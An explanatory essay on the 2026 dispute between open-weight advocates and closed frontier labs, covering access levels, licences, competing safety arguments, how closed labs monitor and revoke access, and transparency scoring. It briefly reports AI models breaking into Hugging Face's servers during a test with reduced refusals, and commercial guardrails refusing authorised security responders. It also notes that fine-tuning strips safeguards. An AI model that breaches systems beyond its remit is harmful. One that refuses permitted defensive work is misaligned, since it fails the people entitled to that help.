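# Open-source AI advocates and frontier labs on transparency and the governance of AI

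## Who is arguing, and what "open" means

AI developers disagree about whether everyone should be able to download the most capable models. Advocates of open models argue that powerful models are safer and easier to govern when outsiders can download, inspect and modify them. The leading American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, keep their best models on machines they control and sell access that they can monitor and cut off. The disagreement goes back to 2019, when OpenAI held back a language model for fear of misuse. It became a dispute about regulation in 2023, and by July 2026 officials in Washington were weighing action against Chinese models that anyone can download.

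### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A language model is essentially a huge collection of numbers called weights. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of weights during training until the model can predict text and then produce it, and the weights end up holding most of what the model has learned. They are stored as a file, so people can copy them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (for practical purposes, weights), and Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes.

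Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. Even Meta's Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers, as Patience noted in *Edition 15* (2026) of a newsletter on the AI industry.

The holder can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change how it behaves. Fine-tuning can adapt a general model to legal drafting, medical notes or a language with few speakers online. It can also remove safeguards, the measures that keep a model from helping with harm. Some safeguards are trained into the weights, such as a habit of refusing certain requests. Others run on the developer's servers, where they filter inputs and outputs and monitor accounts. Someone who downloads the weights can train away the built-in safeguards and run the model without the server-side ones. The *International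 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, rates safeguards on downloadable models as much easier to remove and adds that nobody can recall weights once they are public.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and it doesn't require access to the original model's weights. A rival can collect a closed model's answers through its ordinary paid service, which is why closed labs complain that rivals copy capabilities the labs never published.

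### The ladder of access

A developer can give partial access to a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and later writers adopted the scheme with small changes. The International AI Safety Report has seven levels. Five levels are enough to place the models in this dispute.

| Step | What outsiders can do | Example |
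|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing; only the developer's staff use the model | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted service | Use the model through an app, or through an API, the interface by which other programs send it requests | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) |
| API with fine-tuning | Also train a customised version, which stays on the developer's servers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download the model, run it anywhere and alter it | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) |
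| Full open source | Also study and rebuild it from the training code and a full account of the data | OLMo (Ai2) |

Two of these examples are dated. Flamingo is a research model from 2022, and outsiders can name a newer model on the bottom step only if its developer discloses it. The International AI Safety Report used GPT-5 as its example of fine-tuning by API in February 2026, and OpenAI now has newer models.

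A closed model is on one of the first three steps. Researchers call the second and third steps "structured access". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes this as the developer offering a model's abilities through an interface where it can enforce rules, watch for misuse and revoke access. A developer can move a model up the ladder at any time but cannot bring it back down from the fourth step. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but a determined person will find a copy someone else kept.

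### Open weights are not open source

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, but it usually comes without the training data or training code. Open-source AI comes with the weights, the training code, and either the training data or a full account of it, under a licence that lets people use, study, modify and share the model. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know what went into a model, but in everyday use "open-source" covers both, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) pointed out while rejecting the choice between open and closed as a false dichotomy.

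The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that keeps the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It starts from those four freedoms and requires a developer to provide the model's parameters, the complete code used to train and run it, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The third requirement is the contested one. A developer may withhold data it cannot lawfully share, provided it describes where the data came from and how it selected, labelled and filtered them.

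Few well-known models qualify as open source. In training slides from January 2025, the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source offices, listed OLMo and Pythia among the examples of open-source AI and named Meta's Llama, Mistral's Mixtral and IBM's Granite as models that fall short. Specialists disagree about borderline models. The OSPO Alliance also included BLOOM, a model from a large research collaboration, among its examples, but the International AI Safety Report places it one level below fully open because its licence restricts some uses.

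Kimi K3 shows how easily "open-weight" and "open-source" are confused. In its release announcement, *Kimi-K3* (2026), Moonshot AI promised an "open 3T-class model" with open weights. A day after the release, Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported that it was open-source under a modified version of the MIT licence, one of the most permissive software licences. Willison read the terms, which require a company that sells access to hosted models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Because this restricts the freedom to use the model for any purpose without asking permission, K3 is open-weight but not open-source. Willison credits Moonshot with using the right term in its own materials.

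The word "transparency" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the model or to the company that made it. Transparency about the model is what people can learn from released weights, data and code, while transparency about the developer is what they can learn about its tests, decisions, internal use and incidents. A company can release weights while saying little about how it tested them, or keep its weights secret but publish a long system card, which is a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards released alongside the model.

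### What each party stands to gain

Researchers and non-profits have the simplest stake on the open side because they need models whose inner workings they can study. Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, builds OLMo, and EleutherAI, a non-profit lab, built Pythia. According to Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data*, EleutherAI and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, both endorsed the Open Source Initiative's definition, and EleutherAI's executive director, Stella Biderman, described transparency as the core of the lab's mission when it did so. The Linux Foundation, which gives shared software projects a neutral home, is also in this group. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, worried that researchers could lose access to Chinese models, which he called a big problem for research. Hugging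 Face employs policy researchers (Solaiman was one when she proposed the ladder), but it is also a company built on hosting the models that others release.

Other companies profit when models spread widely. Nvidia makes most of the chips that run them, and NDTV's opinion piece *The Great AI Rift* quotes its chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying in August 2026 that free AI should be great for chips. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and Amazon released its first open-weight model in December 2026. Wei Sun of the research firm Counterpoint thinks such models may steer work towards their makers' cloud services and hardware but considers lasting revenue uncertain, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. Mistral, in Paris, has used open weights to win a following against much larger American rivals.

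Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving a model away costs it little and hurts competitors who charge for theirs. Its commitment to openness has wavered. It built a following with the open-weight Llama models from February 2023, then launched Muse Spark as a closed product in April 2026. In August it published the weights of the small Muse Glimmer models, along with a 6,500-word essay by Mark Zuckerberg in favour of open AI. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Nolan (2026) read this partly as an attempt to regain momentum after weaker models. In October Meta released its most advanced model, Muse Wonder, as a closed product, and three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open.

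The Chinese labs, chiefly DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, have their own reason to publish weights: they are short of chips. American export controls have limited their supply since 2022. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, argued in Scientific American that publishing the weights solves part of this problem, since other companies then run the model on their own machines. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven providers offering K3 through one marketplace, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and API access, and its licence makes the larger hosts negotiate with it. Openness also suits Beijing's diplomacy. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called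 for open source and sharing in AI.

The closed labs sell access to their models, and publishing the weights would give that product away. Anthropic depends on these sales most visibly. Its share prospectus attributes "substantially all of our revenue" to its AI tools, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, whereas Google also earns money from advertising. Free models are already putting pressure on prices. At Vercel, a platform that routes requests among AI models, open models handled more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13% in April, although Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. In Patience's reading, open models need not win the market to set its prices. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its stockholders' returns against a stated public purpose, which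 is the responsible development of advanced AI, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This duty leaves the company plenty of room to conclude that its stockholders' interests and its public purpose agree.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Even if he is right, the safety argument could still be sound, and Nvidia's case for free models could be sound even if it is self-interested. Nearly every company in this debate has taken the position that best serves its business, so motive is a very poor guide to who is right. A position that goes against its holder's interests is somewhat better evidence. For example, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a ban on open-weight models while conceding that one would protect American AI companies from competition.

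### From GPT-2 to the July 2026 letter

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a small version, citing the risk that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November. It then released no new language model weights for almost six years.

Meta took the opposite approach. It offered the first Llama to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights leaked within days. On 18 July 2023 it released Llama 2 for general download and most commercial use. A week later Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks within two or three years, and that the growth of ever larger open models was heading down a dangerous path. The Information described a division between Meta and two other companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which were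 asking governments to regulate the most capable models. On 31 October, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit, Mozilla published a joint statement in which more than 70 signatories described openness as a way to make AI safer and warned against rushing into the wrong kind of regulation.

Both camps argued mostly about American models until January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Google already had an open-weight family, Gemma, which had been downloaded more than 300 million times by July 2026. OpenAI and Google both kept their strongest models closed.

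Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and promised to release the weights on the 27th. The model was close enough to the best American models to alarm people in Washington and Silicon Valley. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism". Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Its headline described the companies as uniting, but they issued no joint statement, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances were not an argument against openness.

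On 24 July, Huang posted an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Mozilla, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Anthropic never signed. On 27 July, Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban, but he disputed the letter's claims about safety.

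The signatures are a poor guide to who belongs in which camp. OpenAI and Google signed a letter that committed them to nothing, but neither joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia assembled three days later to build and share security tools (Shivam, *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*). Ai2, whose OLMo meets the highest level of openness, is absent even from the long list of names in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

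## The case for openness and the case for control

The letter of 24 July 2026 and Amodei's reply three days later contain most of the arguments both sides still use. They agree more than the surrounding quarrel suggests. Both accept that published weights cannot be recalled and that open models are good for competition, and neither calls for a ban. They disagree about whether openness makes the most capable models safer.

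### The open case

Most of the letter that Microsoft, Nvidia and the other first signatories published is about economics. Open weights, they argue, let a start-up or a university build on an advanced model without training one, push prices down, and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. Safety takes up two paragraphs. Put in order, the argument there is:

1. A closed model can fail, or suffer a breach or misuse, in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Many researchers can examine an open-weight model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.
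2. Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks, simulate them and respond.
3. When a few closed providers hold the most advanced capabilities, each of them is a single point of failure for everyone who relies on it.
4. Published weights do carry distinct risks, because they leave the developer's control and modified versions are hard to trace. Prohibition is the wrong response to those risks.
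5. Therefore openness may be one of the most important paths to safety. Governments should avoid premature restrictions and tie protections to demonstrated harms.

Events in 2026 gave the third premise its best support. A Commerce Department order forced Anthropic to take two of its newest models offline, and developers who had built products on one of them complained that the shutdown had hurt them, according to The Information's *Salesforce Employees Worry Over Anthropic’s Invasion of Slack*. Nobody could have switched off a downloaded model in that way. But a popular open model is also a shared dependency. If thousands of products run on the same weights and someone discovers how to manipulate the model, no one can repair every copy at once.

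Evidence also supports the second premise. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reported that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, a commercial model's guardrails blocked Hugging Face's responders, who turned to an open-weight Chinese model instead. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes this problem as routine. According to the firm, closed services regularly refuse authorised security testing, even when the tester has a contract and written permission, so running open weights locally is currently the only reliable way to do it. But the firm prefers tiered access as the remedy, with fewer restrictions for professionals who can be held to account. If closed labs offered that promptly, defenders could have strong models without everyone else having them,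 so the premise is stronger as a complaint about how closed labs treat defenders now than as an argument for publishing weights.

Even if all the premises hold, they support having some strong open models in the world but don't show that any particular developer should publish its best one. That is presumably why Google and OpenAI could sign. The signatories discuss attackers only in the context of cybersecurity and never mention biology, where Amodei thinks their argument is weakest.

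### The control case

Amodei's statement, *Our position on open-weights models*, which Anthropic published on 27 July, begins with a worry that has little to do with openness. Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government, above all China's, will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or for repression at home. Whether such a model has public weights is irrelevant, in Amodei's view, since the most dangerous one might go only to the Chinese army and security ministry. Open weights enter under a second worry:

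1. Powerful models may help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks. They may also have serious alignment problems, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend.
2. It is very difficult to apply guardrails to an open-weight model or to monitor its use.
3. Nobody can withdraw weights after release.
4. Broad access does not necessarily help defenders more than attackers. In biology a capable model might let someone weaponise a pandemic-level virus quickly with widely available materials, while defence takes years at best, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines.
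5. Therefore all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety tests before release, and the results should decide whether open models are riskier.

The letter's signatories concede the third premise and most of the second, so the argument depends on the first and the fourth. Amodei hedges the fourth, writing that openness is "at least as likely" to hurt defence as to help it. Mark Zuckerberg gave the most developed reply two weeks later in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He points out that people have been able to synthesise harmful compounds for decades and that this has rarely become a significant problem, perhaps because it is less profitable than hacking. He would control physical materials, speed up the approval of new treatments, and change course if harmful examples start to appear.

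Under the third premise, a developer cannot change course once a model's weights are public. The record of few attacks that Zuckerberg cites is evidence, but it comes from a period when would-be attackers had no expert assistant. Both sides are therefore extrapolating about biology, and if Amodei is wrong, his mistake would be easier to correct than Zuckerberg's.

Amodei asks for three policies. The first is to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling, since Amodei believes China cannot overtake the United States without American chips. The second is to act against industrial-scale distillation. The third is the mandatory testing, which would exempt less capable models such as those from start-ups and universities. The testing would have to be global to be effective, and Amodei thinks China might take part because it has its own interest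 in preventing biological weapons. Only the testing requirement deals directly with open weights, while the other two policies mainly address the race with China.

Amodei writes that Anthropic "has never advocated" a ban on open models, and that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce the danger, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He calls models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His statement does not specify what happens to a model that fails its tests. A closed lab can add filters or admit fewer customers, but a developer that wants to publish weights has fewer options. If none of them works, it must either keep the model closed or weaken it. Amodei mentions promising research on making open models safer, so this outcome isn't certain. But without such methods, a testing rule would in effect ban open models above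 some level of capability, even if its supporters don't intend that. Mishcon de Reya considers a capability threshold with exemptions the right structure, and adds that AI labs should not set the threshold alone.

### How a closed lab's controls work together

Closed labs such as Anthropic combine secrecy with a sequence of measures, each meant to catch what the previous one missed.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July, covers a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports, external review and governance. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company promises to publish a risk report every three to six months but describes its roadmap goals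 as "no hard commitments". According to Anthropic (2026), its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public purpose, can request an external review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers.

Before release, the lab tests the model for dangerous abilities. If the results are worrying, it can give users access in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) without human help. The company limited access through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report by Anthropic's own researchers, states that trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

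Once a model is in wider use, automated systems screen requests for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons, and the company can close the accounts responsible, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. In the second half it banned 1.45 million and received 52,000 appeals, of which 1,700 succeeded, according to the blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately*. Anthropic also publishes a system card with the model.

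| Step | What the lab does with a closed model | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Sets out tests and responses in advance | Still works until release; responses that depend on hosting the model no longer apply |
| Tests before release | Looks for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Still works, but testers must also consider what fine-tuning could bring out |
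| Staged access | Admits trusted users first, then others | Can delay publication but ends with it |
| Monitoring | Screens requests and watches accounts | Fails on every copy that someone else runs |
| Revocation | Closes accounts or withdraws the model | Fails for anyone who has the file |
| System card | Reports abilities, tests and safeguards | Still describes the original, but altered copies may behave differently |

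Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor use or revoke access, which makes the earlier steps harder. A closed lab that overlooks a dangerous ability in testing can notice the misuse later and respond. A developer that publishes weights has to get the tests right the first time, both for the released model and for every version that others might make from it. Companies that host open models can monitor their customers, but a customer who dislikes this can switch hosts or buy hardware to run the model.

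The sequence has weaknesses even when the weights stay secret. According to TNW (2026), Amodei concedes that monitoring can often identify accounts used for distillation only after they have taken a great deal. Controls on customers also don't restrain the lab itself. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' refusals for an internal test. The sequence also depends on nobody stealing the weights. Mishcon de Reya argues that secrecy hinders less skilled attackers, does very little against anyone who can steal a model or pay for a training run, and may only delay misuse.

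Secrecy can gain valuable time, however, and Project Glasswing gives a rough idea of how much. About four months separated Mythos Preview from the August release of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai that could also build complete exploits on its own. Fasano and colleagues judged its safeguards easy to bypass and concluded that it significantly increased what attackers could do, though they added that defenders could also benefit from it. The value of those four months depends on how many of the 10,000 vulnerabilities were repaired, and repairing a flaw usually takes longer than finding it.

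### The comparison with open-source software

Much of the case for openness depends on a comparison with open-source software, which runs most of the internet. Microsoft and the other signatories take its history as proof that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. Zuckerberg argues that this is because more people can spot vulnerabilities in open systems, harden them and upgrade to the latest version. This argument is broadly right for software.

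If a program that runs web servers has a bug that lets strangers read passwords, a programmer can open the source code, find the lines responsible, see why they fail and propose a correction. Others check it, the project releases a new version, and server owners have good reason to install it because the bug puts them at risk. Old copies of the program survive, but an attacker gains nothing by running one at home, because the attack needs a victim who hasn't updated.

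Suppose an open-weight model will help someone attack a water company. The behaviour arises from billions of numbers acting together, which researchers can interpret only in part, so no one can look up the lines of code responsible. Researchers find the problem by trying requests and checking the answers, but this cannot prove that a problem is absent. To repair it, the developer trains the model further, checks that the training hasn't disturbed anything else, and publishes a new version. But the attacker keeps the old version, and because the danger comes from that copy, other people's updates don't reduce it.

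The comparison holds for flaws that put a model's own users at risk, but not for abilities that put other people at risk. If a malicious web page can trick a coding model into leaking its user's files, the user wants the repair and will install it, much as the owner of a server would. People call both kinds of problem a "vulnerability" and so misunderstand each other. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reported one such exchange in November 2026. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, had said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Mazin Gilbert, who runs a foundation within the Linux Foundation, responded that people can fix flaws they can see, and that businesses must secure whatever systems they deploy. Gilbert's answer is a good one for a bank choosing a model, but it doesn't address the risk that a criminal will use the same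 model against the bank.

Another problem with the comparison is that weights are not source code. James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI calls open weights "open distribution" in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that met the Open Source Initiative's requirement on training data. Weights are closer to a finished program than to its source code, but unlike most finished programs, they are easy to alter. People can fine-tune a model without understanding how it works, which helps someone who wants to remove safeguards more than someone who needs to show that a flaw is gone.

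Outsiders can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. CAISI, the American government body that tests AI models, published its assessment of the cyber abilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on 17 September, and Anthropic's researchers followed twelve days later. Some of the control side's best evidence about the danger of an open model therefore came from the kind of outside scrutiny that the letter's signatories want to preserve.

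Researchers can also repeat each other's experiments years later on a downloaded model, because it stays the same. The developer of a hosted model can change or withdraw it. Downloaded models allow interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity and needs access that an ordinary API doesn't give. In *Open Language Models* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who helped build OLMo, lists models that researchers relied on although their developers published only the weights, including several generations of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Landay argues that researchers also need the training data to study how it shapes a model's cultural assumptions and to properly audit how fairly the model represents different populations.

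A supporter of control could accept all this and suggest that researchers use smaller or older models. Landay answers that some new behaviour appears only at large scale, so researchers confined to small models would miss it. This serious objection supports giving researchers deep access to the largest models, but public release is only one way to do that.

### Whom does revocation bind?

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, disputes what looks like the strongest part of the case for control, a lab's ability to revoke access. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026), he argues that revocation is a term of the API contract, not a part of the model, so it binds only people who have signed up with the lab. He maintains that the attackers Amodei fears never did. Most developers of the strongest open-weight models are beyond the US government's reach,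 and Hugging Face already hosts two million open models, many of which run on a laptop. In Krikorian's view, no single mechanism could shut them all off.

The two sides agree on part of this. Amodei says that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, which is close to the argument that a rule binding law-abiding users will miss the people it is meant to stop. Krikorian is also right that a closed lab's power to revoke access does not affect the open models already in circulation.

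The claim that attackers were never customers is much harder to defend. Anyone who wants to misuse the strongest closed model needs an account unless they steal the model. The companies that distilled Claude did so through accounts. Anthropic's many bans are weaker evidence than they seem, because the company also bans people for breaking its other terms or for using Claude from an unsupported country. The totals don't measure how many of the banned people were dangerous or how many moved to another model.

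Revocation is therefore useful as long as closed models can do harmful things that open ones can't, but that period is short. Mozilla puts the lag between closed and open models at a little over four months. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that in July the UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber abilities. Once an open model catches up, cutting off a customer achieves little for that level of ability, but the lab still controls access to its next model until open models catch up again. Krikorian shows that this control is temporary and partial, but it would be useless only if the lag disappeared. That would certainly happen if the leading labs published their weights.

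### Safety advocates who stay neutral

Most people who worry about AI catastrophe are not leading the campaign against open weights, though they might be expected to. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander reported that most AI safety organisations had stayed quietly neutral. Alexander knew of none that had made the issue central to its work, though a few had proposed policies that would restrict open weights as a side effect.

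Alexander is neutral too, for reasons that vary by danger. He thinks open weights make less difference to the risk of AI escaping human control than they seem to, because the closed labs don't know how to align their models either. If they learn how, their models will be about six months ahead of the open ones, and Alexander expects that lead to give the world time to prepare.

Alexander worries more about misuse. But governments react to disasters much more readily than they prepare for them, and Alexander expects the first disasters to be small enough to survive. Criminals will use an open model for some very expensive hacks, and the authorities will then ban such models. Even bioterrorism should give some warning, because the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero, and AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times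 as effective. Alexander thinks a campaign for an early ban would use up the safety movement's goodwill and fail anyway, so the movement should save its influence for the risk of an AI takeover, which might come without warning.

Alexander raises the best objection to this reasoning, which is that bioterrorists are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that no one may attempt a small attack before a large one becomes possible. The essay doesn't address a second problem. A ban that follows the first attack can stop new releases, but the model used in that attack will still be on thousands of hard drives. The plan works if the models available at that point are dangerous enough to cause alarm but not a catastrophe.

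Others reject both camps but want action sooner. Hedlin argues that the United States must make developing safer open-weight models a national priority or lose the field to China. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes "selective openness" as a way to keep safe openness possible for later, more capable models. According to Newsroom America, many experts favour a staged release in which a model begins closed and becomes more accessible as confidence in its safety grows. Unlike Alexander's wait-and-see approach, these proposals all need some way to tell when a model is safe enough.

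### Disputes of fact and disputes about power

Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as how much a particular open model adds to what attackers can already do, and whether defenders repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them when both have the same model. The two sides also disagree about how many months open models lag behind and whether any built-in safeguard can survive fine-tuning. Experiments can answer such questions, at least for one model at a time, and both the letter's signatories and Amodei call for rigorous testing.

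They disagree about what to do before those questions are answered. The signatories want protections that respond to demonstrated harms, while Amodei wants developers to test first. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* opposes precautionary limits even at the frontier, where it acknowledges that a model's risks may be unfamiliar. More data would narrow this disagreement but not end it, because it is partly about who should bear the harm from mistakes: start-ups, researchers and customers if a restriction is needless, or the victims of attacks if a release is reckless.

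The other disagreements are about power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in the same MIT Technology Review article, regards preventing a mass concentration of power as the clearest argument for open models. Zuckerberg makes this argument at greatest length. He argues that no superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could be benevolent to everyone, because people want incompatible things. Safety therefore has to come from a balance of power, with many people and companies using strong AI to keep one another in check. For example, someone who alone had a superintelligent lawyer would win cases without deserving to, but courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. In his view, the most dangerous labs are those that train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

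The lawyer example works because the two sides in a court case can match each other. A pandemic has no such sides, and Zuckerberg's essay is at its most tentative on biology. The essay also moves between access to AI and possession of it. A free assistant on Meta's servers spreads access widely but leaves Meta able to change it or switch it off. Only published weights remove that control, and Meta itself declined to publish Muse Spark's weights earlier in 2026, citing safety concerns, as eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reported. Even published weights don't make people equal, because the owner of a thousand data centres can do far more with the same file than the owner of a laptop. Astral Codex Ten also points out that people who download a model can use it but cannot build its successor. Open weights therefore protect people from being cut off but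 do much less to stop a few companies from staying ahead.

Krikorian thinks power is moving from the model to the software around it, which determines what an AI application can access, remember and do. The same open model can run a scam-call operation or a nurses' advice line, depending on that software. If a few companies control the software, customers could be locked in even when the model is free.

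Amodei also worries about concentrated power, specifically the Chinese state's. Mishcon de Reya objects that this is not a safety argument. In the firm's reading, Anthropic opposes AI capability in the wrong state's hands while selling its own models to the American government. The firm accepts that this position may be correct as American policy. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees American government restrictions as a greater threat to liberty and innovation than open models.

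Evidence about risk can't settle which of these concentrations is worst. If tests showed that open models were harmless, Amodei would still want to keep advanced chips out of China. Andy Konwinski already accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) he objects to a handful of private companies deciding who may work at the frontier and which research is permissible. That objection would stand even if everything Amodei fears about misuse proved true.

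## Checking what a developer discloses

A company can be open about its model but secretive about its own conduct, or the reverse, so it helps to judge its openness about each separately.

| Transparency about the model | Transparency about the developer |
|---|---|
| Can outsiders download the weights, and on what licence terms? | Which dangerous abilities did the company test for, and what did it find? |
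| What are the model's size and design, and which other models does it derive from? | Did the company publish those results by launch day? |
| What data did the company train it on, and can anyone inspect them? | Who outside the company tested the model, and with what access? |
| Is the code for training and data processing public? | Which results would have stopped the release, and who decides? |
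| How much computing power did the training take? | How well do the safeguards work, and how does the company watch for misuse? |
| Can anyone confirm that the published data and code produced these weights? | Which incidents has the company reported, including internal ones? |

On any of these questions, a developer may have published nothing, a claim, or evidence that outsiders can check. "We removed personal data before training" is a claim, and the filtering code is evidence for it. A safety score is also only a claim until the company releases the prompts and code others need to rerun the test. It is useful to record which of these a developer has published, because even a very long document can consist almost entirely of claims.

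Each answer should be dated and refer to one exact version of the model, since safety results published two months after launch come too late for anyone who adopted the model on the first day. Saving a copy is also wise, because a developer can remove what it has published. Z.ai once kept a public ledger of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that the ledger later disappeared from the company's website, where the company now says that future findings will go through state vulnerability databases.

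### Thirteen companies scored

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton have done much of this work for thirteen companies. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked each company's flagship model against 100 indicators and gave one point for each piece of information the company disclosed. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its design, risks and release. The remaining 36, called "downstream", cover how people use the model and what the company does about problems.

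Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote reports on themselves. For six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent built on Claude 4. The other ten did not take part. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, didn't reply, and Microsoft and Nvidia declined, although both later signed the July 2026 letter that praised transparency as a route to security.

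Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. They settled their disagreements by discussion, then sent each company its scores and invited corrections, which raised the average score by almost ten points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it put into responding.

The average score in 2025 was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, followed by Writer, which sells AI to businesses, with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. The image company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI shared last place with 14. The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter, so the averages aren't directly comparable. Some companies did disclose less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use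 in 2024 but not in 2025.

Five of the thirteen companies had an open-weight flagship: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta. On average they beat the eight closed developers overall and in all three domains. The scores of the individual companies work out at roughly these means:

| Domain | Open-weight developers (5) | Closed developers (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream, out of 34 | 14 to 15 | just under 6 |
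| Model, out of 30 | 17 | 11 to 12 |
| Downstream, out of 36 | 18 | just under 18 |
| Overall, out of 100 | 50 | 35 |

Two companies account for most of the open developers' lead. IBM and AI21 Labs average 81, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose models are much better known, average 30. Wan and colleagues call these three relatively opaque and conclude that openness correlates with transparency but does not guarantee it. Writer is an outlier among the closed developers. Without IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer, the open and closed developers both average about 30.

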